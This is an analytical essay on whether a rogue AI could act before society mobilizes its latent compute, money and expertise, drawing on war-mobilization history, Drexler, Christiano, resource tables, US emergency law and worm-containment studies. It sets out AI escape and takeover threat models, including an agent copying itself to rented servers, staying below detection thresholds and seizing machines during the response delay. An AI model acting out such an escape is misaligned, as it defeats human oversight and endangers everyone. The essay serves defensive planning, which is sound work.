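# Latent and mobilized resources: could a rogue AI act before a richer world responds?

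## Latent and mobilized resources, and the argument that the richer side wins

A rogue agent is an AI system, running as one copy or many, that pursues its own goals outside anyone's control. Whether it could do great harm depends partly on how its resources compare with the rest of the world's, and by most measures it has far less. The rest of the world has nearly all the money, nearly all the skilled people, and nearly all the compute (processing capacity, chiefly the specialized chips that train and run AI systems). Some researchers have concluded that the richer side should therefore win. But hardly any of those resources are being used to defend against a rogue agent, and redirecting them takes time. If the agent can do something irreversible in that time, the world's greater resources may not help much.

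In war, a country's potential strength can far exceed the forces it has ready. The United States entered the Second World War with the world's largest industrial economy, but its military production took several years to peak. Even Germany, which chose when the war in Europe would start, produced only 20 percent as much in combat munitions in 1939 as in 1944. Klaus Knorr, in the encyclopedia article *Military Power Potential*, uses both countries to illustrate how nations before the nuclear age usually had time to turn economic resources into military strength after fighting broke out.

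Toward the end of that war, Field Marshal Erwin Rommel wrote in a diary that Germany was bound to lose anywhere the Allied transport fleets could reach, once the Allies had beaten the U-boats and American men and supplies could cross the Atlantic. Knorr (1957), in *The Concept of Economic Potential for War*, opens with this remark and adds that the fortunes of the war followed the changing ratio of the two sides' munitions output. Rommel's condition matters because American industry could decide the war in Europe only after it had equipped divisions and ships could carry them there, and until then Germany faced only the forces its enemies had ready.

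### Potential and ready forces

The study of war has long distinguished latent from mobilized resources. Knorr (1956), in *The War Potential of Nations*, grouped the ingredients of a country's latent military strength under economic capacity, the will to fight and the administrative skill of government. Earlier writers had drawn up long lists that ran from frontiers and raw materials to national spirit. Knorr used "war potential" for all the relevant elements of military strength "other than the armed forces themselves". The later encyclopedia article similarly divides national military power into a mobilized part, which is ready for immediate use, and a potential part, which adds to a country's strength only if the country gets the opportunity to mobilize it.

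The same division applies to AI. Latent resources are compute, money, skills and production capacity that serve other uses. Mobilized resources are those already assigned to defense, equipped for it and acting on it. For example, a data center that runs customer-service chatbots is a latent resource, while the security team currently monitoring its network, with the tools and authority to cut off a machine, is a mobilized one. The mobilization delay is the time from the start of a threat until redirected resources take effect against it.

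The delay has four stages: detection, decision, conversion and deployment. Suppose an agent copies itself from the company that built it onto rented servers in several countries. Somebody first has to notice the odd traffic and recognize an escaped AI system rather than an ordinary break-in (detection). Then someone with authority at the company, a cloud provider or a government has to order a response, which may mean cutting off paying customers (decision). The defenders then have to move engineers off their usual projects, switch chips to models that hunt for copies, and write the tools for the hunt (conversion). Finally, they run the tools on the servers where the agent may be hiding and start to remove it (deployment). The mobilization window is the whole period before removal starts, when the attacker faces only what the defenders had ready beforehand.

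A little notation makes the point sharper. Let M₀ be the defensive resources that are ready at the start, L the latent resources, f the fraction of L that society is willing to divert, e the efficiency with which it turns diverted resources into working defenses, and T the mobilization delay. At time t the defenders have

M(t) = M₀, for t < T

M(t) = M₀ + e × f × L, for t ≥ T

The single jump is a simplification, because in reality the world mobilizes its resources gradually. T is the sum of the four stages' lengths if they follow one another, and shorter if they overlap. L does not appear in the first line, so an agent that can achieve its goal before T never has to face the world's latent resources, however large they are.

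The three factors that multiply in the second line correspond roughly to Knorr's three determinants. Economic capacity gives L, motivation governs how much of it a nation will divert, and administrative competence governs how much the diverted resources yield. Competence also affects T, because Knorr counts the speed of making and carrying out decisions as part of efficiency. The make-up of the economy affects T too. In a crisis, the value of potential depends largely on how fast a country can mobilize it, so an economy whose civilian products already resemble what the military needs has more potential than its size alone would suggest. Compute looks promising in this respect, since a chip that answers shoppers' questions can also search server logs. It is less clear whether the people and permissions around the chip can be redirected as easily.

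Knorr also wrote that potential stops counting when a country has no time to mobilize it. Many times before the atomic bomb, one side overran the other too quickly for it to mobilize. A large nuclear war would leave no time at all, because the decisive blows would fall within days. They would also wreck much of the potential itself, so a country facing that threat has to rely on forces it mobilized before the war. Much of the disagreement about rogue AI is over whether the contest would look more like 1939 to 1945 or more like a nuclear exchange.

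### Drexler's well-prepared world

In *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer K. Eric Drexler (2019) gives one of the fuller arguments that a world with advanced AI could hold rogue agents in check. He describes advanced AI as a large and growing collection of AI services, rather than the usual picture of a single mind with plans of its own. An AI service is an AI system that does a bounded task with bounded resources and time, instead of pursuing open-ended goals.

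A main example is a translation system, which takes in a text and returns a translation. It might draw on deep knowledge of chemistry, history or psychology, but if its developers optimize it for quality and low cost, it applies all of that knowledge to the text at hand. Gathering money or avoiding shutdown would waste effort. Drexler expects services like this, including the service of developing new services, to expand until together they can do more or less any task at a superhuman level. On this view, nobody has to build an open-ended agent to get the benefits of superhuman AI.

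Section 32 of the same work applies the idea to superintelligent agents whose goals conflict with human ones. Drexler argues that if AI research itself becomes a set of automated services, very strong services can exist before any very strong rogue agent does. Those services can work on almost anything, including defense, because, according to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis", a system of any level of intelligence could serve more or less any goal. Until the dangerous agents exist, defenders can design and build without a superintelligent adversary interfering, and a civilization that took the matter seriously could put enormous resources into the job. Strong defenses would then already be in place when rogue agents appeared.

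Preparation would begin with AI systems playing out attacks and defenses against one another in simulation. Drexler would tilt the simulated physics in the attackers' favor, then give the defenses as large an advantage in quantity as they turn out to need, so that any design that survives has an ample margin. Defenders would then deploy the resulting security services with more physical and computing resources than they are likely to require. Surveillance would aim only to set a reliable upper limit on the physical capabilities of any untrusted actor. Security measures would keep threats below the level that the defenses can handle. Crude measures might require severe limits on what people may own or build, but well-designed ones could presumably be milder. On hacking, Drexler points to operating systems that already have mathematical proofs of certain security properties.

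The argument that the richer side wins applies to a world that has already mobilized its resources. The section's opening summary states its conclusion for "a well-prepared world, able to deploy extensive, superintelligent-level security resources", which in the notation above has a very large M₀, so T hardly matters. The argument gives no reason to expect the same outcome in a world that has identical AI services but is using them all to translate contracts when an agent escapes. Drexler doesn't claim that it does, and sets aside the hard questions about what people would want, perceive and choose on the way to a well-prepared world.

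The next section of the same work argues that the world's total AI capacity will greatly exceed that of any single system. That is quite likely true, but it is a claim about latent resources (L), not mobilized ones. This section is partly why readers can easily come away with the stronger claim anyway.

The features that make services safe also keep them latent, which makes them somewhat awkward to rely on in an emergency. A service optimized for its task uses as few resources as possible on anything else, and it won't start defensive work by itself. Somebody has to assign it the work, give it access and check the results. An agent with open-ended goals can start on its own plans without waiting for any of that.

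The period of unopposed preparation may also be short. In *Comments on Comprehensive AI Services*, Richard Ngo (2019) was broadly sympathetic to the view that services would come first. He expected them to be able to replace people in most intellectually difficult jobs well before one system could match people at nearly everything. But he thought unified agents would eventually overtake the services, because they would have a more efficient internal structure and push harder to improve themselves. He also doubted that global coordination could stop everyone from building them. General-purpose language models have since made the order less clear, because the same model can translate a document or, with a different set-up around it, work as an agent on a long task. If the service and the agent arrive in the same release, unopposed preparation may last only until somebody loses control of a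 copy.

In a later essay, *Framework for a Hypercapable World*, Drexler puts more weight on speed. AI would expand "implementation capacity", the ability to design, produce and deploy complex systems at scale, and this could allow a late shift to defense, using plans analysts had already drawn up. That amounts to a shorter T with a smaller M₀. It seems a more realistic hope than deploying everything in advance, but it makes the defense depend on the delay again.

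### Superpowers and who has them

Section 31 of *Reframing Superintelligence* draws a distinction that helps describe what an agent would have during the window. In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom describes "cognitive superpowers" in six areas: intelligence amplification, strategic planning, social manipulation, hacking, technology research and economic productivity. As Drexler points out, Bostrom defines a superpower by comparison. An agent has one only if its capabilities in the area substantially exceed those of the rest of civilization combined, so no two agents can have the same superpower at once. Drexler proposes "supercapabilities" for abilities that are merely enormous by present standards. Many AI systems could therefore have a supercapability in hacking without any of them having the superpower.

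Whether an escaped agent has a superpower depends on what one counts as "the rest of civilization". If every chip and every engineer counts, an agent with a tiny fraction of the world's compute has no superpower in anything. During the mobilization window, however, the agent faces only M₀, the resources already mobilized. It could be better at hacking than all the defenders on duty and still much worse than the defenders could be a month later. For that month, its position would be close to the one Bostrom describes.

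### The strategy-stealing assumption

The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano made a more abstract argument for the richer side in 2019. Suppose unaligned AI (AI whose goals conflict with human ones) controls 1 percent of the world's resources and humans control the other 99 percent, with help from AI that does what they want. The human share could be divided into 99 groups, each with as much as the unaligned AI has. Whatever the unaligned AI does to gain influence over the future, each group could do something equivalent and gain about as much influence, in a form it can later use as it likes. Christiano calls this premise the strategy-stealing assumption. If it holds, the unaligned AI, which started with 1 percent of the resources, should end up with about 1 percent of the influence.

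The arithmetic comes from a theorem by Jessica Taylor in *strategies for coalitions in unit sum games*. In a unit-sum game, every player submits an action and then receives a nonnegative share of a fixed prize, with the shares adding up to 1. The game is symmetric if swapping the players' actions just swaps their shares. Suppose coalition A contains at least k/(k+1) of the players, for some whole number k, and coalition B contains the rest. A can then form k groups, each the size of B, and any players left over may do anything. Each group chooses its actions at random exactly as B does, independently of the other groups.

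By symmetry, each of these groups expects the same share as B. Call that share b. There are k + 1 such groups if B is included, and together they cannot receive more than the whole prize:

(k + 1) × b ≤ 1, so b ≤ 1/(k + 1)

A receives everything that B does not, which is at least k/(k+1). With k = 99, this gives Christiano's 99 percent. The theorem guarantees the majority about its own share, with nothing extra for being large. A commenter on Taylor's post pointed out that the general bound cannot be improved.

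The promise also depends on things that a real majority might not have. A picks its policy knowing B's, and a real majority would likewise need to know something about its opponent's strategy in order to copy it. According to Taylor, the major problem is that the right way to gain resources in the real world depends on circumstances such as location, so it isn't obvious what copying another's strategy would even mean. The game also leaves out time, since all the players act once and simultaneously. For the promise to hold in the real world, the 99 groups would have to start growing when the agent does, but they don't grow during the mobilization delay.

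Before the majority detects the agent, it has no policy to copy and, if the agent has hidden well, may not know that it has an opponent. After detection, the majority still has to convert its resources. Until it finishes, it owns 99 times as much as the agent but does not have 99 groups equipped to do what the agent does. The strategy-stealing assumption asserts only that a good strategy exists for the majority. One can accept that and still doubt that the majority would find the strategy and follow it in time.

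A simple example shows how much the majority loses by responding late. Suppose the agent starts with 1 unit of resources against everyone else's 99, and its resources double at a steady rate while theirs stay constant. The agent draws level after about 6.6 doublings (log₂ 99 ≈ 6.6). If the majority instead responds after two doublings and then grows at the agent's rate, the ratio stays at 4 to 99 and the agent ends up with just under 4 percent of the total. This would be a bearable, one-time loss for the majority. Christiano similarly argues that unaligned AI might gain a one-time advantage if it cares more about the far future than people do, but that the basic dynamic would remain the same.

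That reassurance could fail in two ways. The delay might be long compared with the agent's doubling time, so the one-time loss would be most of what there was to lose. Or the agent might use the window to stop the majority from ever joining in, by destroying it or seizing the machines it would need, even if the majority would have been strong enough a month later.

### Reluctance to commit resources

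Even if the majority notices the threat in time, it may hold back. Seth Herd (2024) bases an objection on this possibility in *If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* Herd assumes that developers build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI with broadly human-level abilities or better, that reliably follows its human owners' orders. AGI then spreads to more and more owners, each of whom could order it to hide, set up factories that build more factories, improve its own intelligence and develop new weapons. It could put the factories underground or far from Earth to hide them from the authorities. Herd thinks the first owner to pursue this strategy without restraint probably wins.

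Decent people would be slow to give such an order because they don't want to turn the economy over to weapons or risk mass destruction. The owner who doesn't wait is therefore likely to be the worst of them. This argument applies to a rogue agent at least as well as to a ruthless owner, since a rogue agent has no population to feed and no voters to persuade.

In the notation above, the attacker's f is close to 1 and everyone else's is small. An attacker who holds 1 percent of the world's resources and commits all of it can therefore match a majority that commits about 1 percent of its own.

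One commenter saw a tension in the scenario. If whoever attacks first wins, defenders could also win by moving first. They could carry out what AI safety researchers call a pivotal act, a single decisive step that prevents anyone else from building dangerous AI. If such an act is too difficult, an attacker couldn't secure a lasting victory either. Herd concedes that the capabilities are the same, but replies that a pivotal act could be possible yet bloody, so responsible people keep putting it off. A similar exchange arises over growth. It is fair to say that defenders could also use AI to grow fast, but the objection was about what each side would be willing to do.

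The programmer Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, makes a version of the reply that does bear on the delay. Buterin (2025), in *My response to AI 2027*, answers a widely read scenario in which AI escapes human control within a few years and kills most people with engineered pathogens. Buterin argues that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories and solar farms by 2030, the second-strongest can fit our buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by then. Buterin grants that in 2025 people were slow and much of government still ran on pen and paper, but argues that one can't assume the attacker has 2030 technology while the defender still works as people did in 2025. This seems right about conversion and deployment, which better AI should speed up for everybody. It helps less with detection and decision, because filters protect people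 only if somebody orders them before the pathogen is in the air.

Past war budgets are perhaps the best evidence against permanent reluctance. The United States spent about 14 percent of its national output on defense at the height of the Korean War and around 10 percent in the years after it. At the height of the Second World War, according to Knorr, the major industrial belligerents devoted 40 to 50 percent of their output to defense. The economist A. C. Pigou gave an estimate close to the upper figure. He thought industrial nations of the early twentieth century could turn about half their productive capacity to war by working more, consuming less, investing less and running down what they already had. If the majority in the example above committed 45 percent instead of 1 percent, it would outweigh the attacker by about 45 to 1.

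So f isn't fixed. Knorr describes societies that strongly prefer peace but will make very large efforts once they feel sufficiently provoked, though the threshold may be high. Much of the reluctance objection therefore depends on the decision stage, and on how long it takes for the threat to look bad enough. With an open attack, this might take only days. An agent that rents servers, pays its bills and hurts nobody visibly does very little to provoke people, and a capable agent would have good reason to stay below the threshold for as long as it could. Herd cites an analysis by Eli Tyre that supports this view. In that analysis, the case for striking first depends on whether the decisive weapons favor the attacker or the more intelligent side, and on whether somebody could develop them cheaply or quietly. Reluctance is therefore a serious problem when the attacker can grow unnoticed, and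 a much smaller one when it has to show itself early.

Settling any of these arguments requires numbers for the delay and for what an agent could do during it. The delay depends partly on the resources, since chips, money, specialists and factories differ greatly in how fast they can be put to a new use. Computer security records show how long organizations take to notice an intrusion, decide what to do and repair their software. The world wars show how long industry takes to convert, and pandemics show how people respond to a threat that is growing exponentially. We can then compare the delay with how fast a rogue agent could multiply and what it would have to achieve before the defenders mobilized, and estimate how much of the delay preparation could remove and what that would cost.

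## Listing what could be redirected and how quickly each resource moves

The world's latent resources are compute, money and expertise. The total amount of each is a poor guide to the delay, which also depends on who can reassign the resource, what stops working if they do, and whether it suits defensive work. On these criteria, compute is the quickest to move, money is rarely the obstacle, and trained people are the scarcest.

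### Compute

Analysts usually measure AI compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the computing power of one Nvidia H100, an AI chip from 2022. Epoch AI, a nonprofit that tracks the industry, estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that chip companies had sold about 20 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. Fewer were running, because chips take time to install. About 16 million were in operation if installation takes three months, or about 12 million if it takes six.

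The stock roughly tripled in 2025, and Epoch AI expected similar growth in 2026. Li gives a slightly lower rate for compute, 2.6 times a year, in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year*. At those rates, cumulative sales would reach 50 to 60 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2026. Because that figure is an extrapolation, the shares below use figures for the end of 2025, when there are also estimates of who was using the chips.

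Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 percent of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. So in an emergency, a government could reach most of the world's AI chips by calling five companies. But the owner of a chip often doesn't decide how it is used. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners*, the big cloud companies rent chips to customers, supply them to their own AI laboratories, and use them to run products such as the systems that choose ads and posts. OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use.

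Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much AI computing power the leading developers were using in December 2025. Its median estimates are 1.7 million H100-equivalents for OpenAI, 1.6 million for Google DeepMind, 1.2 million for Anthropic, 1 million for Meta's AI laboratory and 0.6 million for SpaceXAI. These total 6.1 million, or about 38 percent of the 16 million in operation. Smaller AI companies, recommendation systems and many other uses accounted for the rest.

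In 2025, OpenAI split its compute about evenly between serving customers and research, which includes training new models. Figures for safety research are much harder to find. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan 2026), an economic model of a pause in AI development, assumes that a laboratory at full speed puts 50 percent of its compute into making models more capable and 5 percent into safety. If all five developers put 5 percent into safety, the total would be about 300,000 H100-equivalents, or 2 percent of the world's running stock. Even this would overstate the mobilized resources (M₀), because most safety research tries to make models behave better and has little to do with finding escaped ones.

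The research share of compute looks like the best thing to redirect. When a laboratory suspends a training run, it loses time against its competitors, but no hospital or bank loses a service. If the other four developers split their compute as OpenAI does, about 3 million H100-equivalents were doing research at the end of 2025. The five companies could have freed nearly a fifth of the world's running AI compute without breaking a promise to any customer, although each would have had a reason to wait for the other four.

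How much defensive work this compute could do depends on how long the requests are. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimated how much text the world's Nvidia Blackwell chips, about 40 percent of total supply, could generate with Kimi K2.6, a freely downloadable model. The chips could write about 20 billion tokens (words or parts of words) a second with requests of 8,000 tokens, but only 500 million, a fortieth as much, with requests of 128,000 tokens. Searching server logs for a hidden agent resembles the long requests. However, much of that work is reading, which slows less, from about 160 billion tokens a second in short requests to 64 billion in long ones.

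Even the low figure of 500 million tokens a second would be enough to run about 14 million AI agents at once, at 35 tokens a second each, the slowest speed the estimate allows. One percent of that capacity would run about 140,000. The total is probably several times higher by now, since Li found that capacity for running agents grew 4.6-fold in a year.

### Money

The AI industry has already committed most of the money it spends. Epoch AI estimates that capital spending on AI was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, or almost 1 percent of world output. Much of it pays for chips and buildings that companies ordered well in advance. According to a June 2026 analysis in Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, capital spending at the five largest cloud companies was on track to exceed their cash from operations in the third quarter. A company in that position has to borrow or use up savings to keep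 building. It can cancel orders in an emergency, but it would then owe suppliers and lenders, and it would have less compute a year later.

Liquid funds are easier to use. The same five companies probably hold a few hundred billion dollars in cash and easily sold securities (an order-of-magnitude estimate). Their managers could likely commit a few billion within days but would need board approval for much more.

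A few billion dollars would rent a lot of compute at first. OpenAI reportedly spent $16 billion on cloud compute in 2025, while its fleet grew from about 400,000 to 1.7 million H100-equivalents. If the fleet averaged a million, then renting a million H100-equivalents costs about $1.3 billion a month, or $1.7 billion after the roughly 30 percent rise in rental prices that Epoch AI reports for 2026. *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic alone spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, about twice that monthly rate.

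Public money is slower, and the funds that exist for emergencies are fairly small. Title III of the US Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the government invest in domestic industry. GAO's *Defense Production Act*, a report by the auditors who work for Congress, found that federal agencies made 222 such investments, worth about $3.2 billion, between fiscal years 2018 and 2024. The government does not hold this money in reserve for a crisis. Roll Call's *Defense Production Act funds steered to GOP-backed energy projects* (2026) described the latest recipient in October as a pipeline to carry natural gas from Pennsylvania to New York.

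Congress can move much faster when an emergency is obvious. It passed $40 billion in emergency funding three days after the attacks of September 11, 2001, and the president signed it four days later. A rogue AI that had only rented some servers would give Congress much less reason to act quickly.

### Expertise

Figures for people are much less reliable than figures for chips, and the ones here are order-of-magnitude estimates. Perhaps 5 million people work in computer security worldwide. Most of them maintain ordinary protections, such as access controls and software updates, for one employer. If one in fifty investigates and contains intrusions full time, there are about 100,000 incident responders. Probably between 1,000 and 3,000 people work full time on AI safety, and few of them have ever removed an intruder from a network.

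Employers can reassign their own staff in an afternoon. But a bank or hospital that lends out its security team is less protected while they are away, perhaps just when an agent is looking for machines to break into. Incident responders suit the work best, but they are usually busy with other break-ins. AI safety researchers know how models behave and might predict what an escaped one would try. They would be more useful advising the responders than replacing them.

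Training more people takes too long to help in the first weeks. A good software engineer could probably learn to run a prepared search tool in a few weeks, but becoming a competent incident responder takes roughly one or two years, and becoming an independent AI safety researcher may take two to four. The pool of possible recruits is large. Epoch AI uses a figure of about 30 million software engineers and cites a 2025 survey in which 47 percent of developers used AI every day, so about 14 million engineers may already be used to directing AI tools.

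AI labor could make up for much of this shortage. Each new incident responder takes as long to train as the last, but running another copy of a trained model requires only a chip. The 140,000 agents in the example above would outnumber the world's human responders. People would still have to approve drastic steps, such as cutting off a customer, and catch mistakes. If one person could oversee ten agents, this would take 14,000 people, or about one in seven of all incident responders.

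### Priority orders

Governments have some powers to make companies serve them first. The best known is in Title I of the Defense Production Act, which the Commerce Department applies to industrial goods through its Defense Priorities and Allocations System. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Clarifications and Updates to Defense Priorities and Allocations System Regulation* (2024) divides the system into priorities, which put certain contracts ahead of others, and allocations, which let the government direct materials, services and facilities to particular uses.

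A contract with priority is called a rated order. According to FEMA, the US disaster agency, a business that receives one must accept it if it normally sells the item or service and can meet the delivery terms. If the business cannot fill all its orders on time, it must reschedule the unrated ones. According to NDIA, an association of defense companies, there are two grades of rated order: DO, which takes priority over ordinary commercial orders, and DX, which takes priority over both.

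Agencies routinely use priority ratings. GAO reports that they placed more than 2.5 million from fiscal years 2018 to 2024, or about a thousand a day, for things such as military aircraft and ships. An AI emergency would not need to be a war to qualify, because *Subpart 11.6* of the federal purchasing rules counts emergency preparedness and the protection of critical infrastructure as national defense.

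Cloud computing seems to fall within these powers. A cloud company normally sells computing time, so it would apparently have to accept an order for the use of 50,000 chips, even if that meant moving other customers. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Defense Priorities and Allocations System Program (DPAS)* describes the system as covering services and facilities as well as materials. It excludes employment contracts, so the government could buy a security firm's services ahead of other clients but could not draft its engineers.

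A rated order buys a service such as computing time, but it is much less clear that it could make a company hand over a customer's logs or shut down a model, which a defender would also want. A developer might also argue that it doesn't "normally sell" an unreleased model, or a version of its model without the usual restrictions on hacking. That could matter, because AI tools have already refused to help some defenders.

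The US government has used the Defense Production Act on AI companies, but not to respond to a rogue AI. The Biden administration used it to obtain the results of safety tests (Boak, 2024, *AI companies to start safety test reports under Defense Production Act*). The Act came up again in February 2026, when the Pentagon gave Anthropic an ultimatum in a dispute over how the government could use the company's AI (Grantham-Philips, 2026, *What to know about Defense Protection Act and the Pentagon’s Anthropic ultimatum*). President Donald Trump has said that existing laws, including the Act, are enough to deal with threats from AI. Experts replied that nobody had tested such tools on the most advanced models (Phillips, 2026, *Powerful Cold War-era tool Trump could use in an AI emergency*). The Act is due to expire in December 2026 unless Congress renews it.

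Other governments have comparable powers, with different limits. The European Union's Chips Act of 2023 allows priority orders to some chip makers during a declared shortage, which would help with new chips but not rented ones. Britain's Civil Contingencies Act of 2004 lets ministers requisition property in an emergency, and China's National Defense Mobilization Law of 2010 allows the requisition of civilian resources. Both are worded broadly enough to cover a data center, but how they would apply to computing time on shared machines is uncertain. American law reaches the owners of most AI chips, but not Chinese companies, which held about 2 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025. That figure relies on an estimate in Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's total.

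### Minutes for a data center, months for a factory

The main argument for a short delay is that AI services need almost no conversion. In the Second World War, car factories took many months to install new machine tools and find new suppliers before they could build tanks. A data center can switch to defensive work by stopping one program and starting another, using the same chips, power and cooling. If the chips already run a general-purpose model, the operator may only have to send it different instructions.

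Whole data centers can change users easily. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, a Memphis site with about 300,000 H100-equivalents, from its competitor xAI (now part of SpaceX), and nobody had to rebuild the site. AI companies can also free capacity quickly by lowering the limits they already place on each customer's use. Developers were complaining about such limits in the spring of 2026, according to an interview in Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch*. A company that lowered every customer's limit by a tenth could free thousands of chips without cutting anyone off.

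This is a good argument about the physical part of conversion, where AI differs from almost everything nations have mobilized before. But it applies only to chips that already exist, after somebody has decided to use them. The other parts of conversion can take much longer than a few minutes.

Contracts are probably the easiest obstacle to overcome. A cloud company can break one and pay compensation, and a rated order gives it some legal protection. Training material from the Bureau of Industry and Security (2024) includes a section on how the regulation protects companies against claims. But somebody still has to choose which customers to move, because nearly every chip that a defender takes will already be in use. Epoch AI estimates that the use of AI models grows about tenfold a year, while the capacity to run them grows 3.4-fold.

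Some of those cloud users are essential, including hospitals, banks, power companies and the security companies that would be leading the defense. An operator who cleared a data center in a hurry might shut down part of that defense. Separating essential customers from the rest could take days if nobody had drawn up a list beforehand.

Network access is harder still. A hundred thousand agents can't do much unless they can read the logs of the networks where the rogue agent may be hiding, and those networks belong to thousands of organizations, each with its own passwords, privacy rules and lawyers. A cloud company can see traffic entering and leaving a customer's machines, but it usually can't look inside them without the customer's permission. Getting access seems likely to take weeks, and more compute doesn't speed it up.

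Incompatible software can also hinder redirection. Google's capacity is mostly TPUs, chips it designed itself, and programs written for Nvidia chips won't run on them unchanged. The leading models are an exception, since Anthropic already rents Nvidia, Google and Amazon chips. If the escaped agent is a copy of the best available model, defenders might also hesitate to give 100,000 more copies access to their networks. They might have to use a weaker model or spend time checking the strong one.

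### New chips and memory

If defenders want more compute than they can take from other uses, they have to wait for new chips. One company, TSMC, makes nearly all advanced AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. Three companies make most of the high-bandwidth memory that the chips need. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components explorer*, this memory was perhaps the tightest limit on production in late 2025, and before that the limit was packaging, the step that joins chip and memory.

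In wartime a government can usually take scarce parts from civilian buyers. But Epoch AI found that AI chips used over 90 percent of this kind of memory produced in 2025, so there are few other buyers to take it from. A priority order could therefore change who receives AI chips but do little to increase their number.

The SuperDataScience podcast episode *Tokenmaxxing vs AI Hardware Bottlenecks* gives waits of 36 to 52 weeks for Nvidia's data center chips, though it is a weaker source than the others here. A priority order would arrive sooner by taking another buyer's place. The chips then need a building, and GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026) reports that new AI data centers take between just over a year and about 3.6 years to build. Installation in an existing building takes weeks or months. New production could matter in a struggle that lasts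 a year, but it would do almost nothing in the first month.

### Estimates by resource

The table brings these figures together. Totals marked "sourced" come directly from the publications above, and those marked "derived" are calculated from them using the assumptions already given. The three middle columns give estimates of what defenders could redirect in a serious emergency, with time counted from when somebody with authority decides to do it. The percentages are cumulative and could easily be wrong by a factor of three.

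By these estimates, about 6 percent of running AI compute could be redirected within a day, 22 percent within a month and 47 percent within a year. The one-year figure is close to the share of output that the main industrial powers devoted to defense at the height of the Second World War. The one-day figure might be enough to run several hundred thousand agents, if they had networks to search and people to supervise them. Reserving compute in advance, as some have proposed, would raise the one-day figure but would not fix the shortage of network access and supervisors.

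| Resource | Total | Within a day | Within a month | Within a year | Limiting step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research compute at five leading AI developers | 3 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (derived) | 25% | 75% | Nearly all | Agreement to stop training runs |
| All other running AI compute | 13 million H100-equivalents, end of 2025 (derived) | 1–2% | 10% | 35% | Sorting essential customers from others |
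| New AI chips | 30–40 million H100-equivalents a year (derived) | None | Under 5% | 50% | Memory supply and installation |
| Capital spending on AI | Nearly $1 trillion a year (sourced) | Almost none | 2% | 25% | Signed orders and debt |
| Liquid funds of the five largest cloud companies | A few hundred billion dollars (estimate) | 1% | 10% | 50% | Board approval |
| US federal spending | About $7 trillion a year (estimate) | Under 0.1% | 1% | 5–10% | A vote in Congress |
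| Computer security specialists | 5 million people (estimate) | 1% | 5% | 20% | Employers' need for their own protection |
| Incident responders | 100,000 people (estimate) | 10% | 50% | 75% | Access to affected networks |
| AI safety researchers | 1,000–3,000 people (estimate) | 25% | 75% | Nearly all | Small numbers and little experience of intrusions |

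## Delays in noticing an attack, deciding to act and repairing software

The estimates in that table are measured from when somebody with authority decides to redirect a resource. Before that decision, defenders have to notice the attack and agree on what it is, and afterwards they have to repair the software that let the attacker in. In the cases below, these steps took people from under an hour to several months, while the fastest attacking program needed about ten minutes.

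### Code Red and Slammer

A computer worm is a program that copies itself from machine to machine through software flaws, without anyone having to open a file. Moore, Shannon and Brown (2002), in *Code-Red*, traced the Code Red worm, which infected more than 359,000 computers in less than 14 hours on July 19, 2001. At its peak, it infected more than 2,000 new machines a minute.

The number of machines infected with Code Red doubled about every 37 minutes. Growing from one machine to 359,000 takes about 18.5 doublings, or 11.4 hours at that rate. The actual spread took longer, which fits the slowdown at the end of any such outbreak, when the worm mostly hits machines it has already infected.

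Slammer, which appeared on January 25, 2003, was far faster. The number of infected machines at first doubled about every 8.5 seconds. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *Inside the Slammer Worm* that it infected at least 75,000 machines and reached more than 90 percent of the vulnerable ones within 10 minutes. It might have reached them even sooner, but after about three minutes its own traffic was clogging the networks it used to spread. Slammer carried no destructive instructions, but the congestion led to canceled flights and cash machine failures.

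Within an hour, many sites were blocking Slammer's traffic, which was easy to recognize and used a channel that few important services needed. But even the earliest blocks came long after the worm had infected almost every machine it could, so they relieved the congestion without limiting the spread. Slammer was also easy to notice because it never stopped searching for new machines to infect. Moore and colleagues thought that if it had stopped searching after ten minutes, identifying the attack would probably have taken hours or days, and defenders might never have found many of the infected machines.

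### How fast and how complete a response has to be

Moore, Shannon and colleagues, in *Internet Quarantine*, asked in 2003 what it would take to contain a worm like Code Red. They used a standard model from epidemiology:

di/dt = β × i × (1 − i)

Here i is the share of vulnerable machines that the worm has infected, and β is the rate at which one infected machine finds vulnerable ones. While i is small, growth is exponential, with a doubling time of ln 2 / β. In their simulations, each infected machine tried 10 random addresses a second out of about 4.3 billion, of which 360,000 belonged to vulnerable machines. An infected machine therefore found a victim about every 20 minutes, and the number of infected machines doubled about every 14 minutes, more than twice as fast as with the real Code Red.

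The simulations compared two defenses. Blacklisting blocks all traffic from machines that defenders know to be infected, while content filtering blocks any message that contains the worm's code. The reaction time covered everything from detecting the worm to switching on the defense. If every network took part, holding infections to 1 percent for a day required defenders to react within 20 minutes with blacklisting or within two hours with content filtering.

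The 20-minute limit is the time an infected machine takes to find its next victim. If defenders take longer than that, each machine has usually passed the worm on before they block it, so blacklisting never keeps pace with new infections. A filter stops all the copies at once, so defenders only have to deploy it before the worm has infected many machines.

A rogue agent would probably be closer to the harder case. Moore and colleagues noted that if a worm keeps changing its code, defenders may need a separate signature for every infected machine, which makes filtering no better than blacklisting. Copies of a capable AI agent could similarly write their own tools and vary their behavior, so defenders would have to find copies one by one, faster than the agent could make new ones. But an agent would multiply much more slowly than a worm because each copy needs scarce chips.

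Luck also affected how fast the simulated worm spread. After four hours without any defense, it had infected 55 percent of vulnerable machines on average, but more than 80 percent in the worst 5 percent of runs, where a few lucky early hits gave it a head start. The researchers judged each defense by how it did in 95 percent of runs, because a system designed for the average outbreak would regularly fail.

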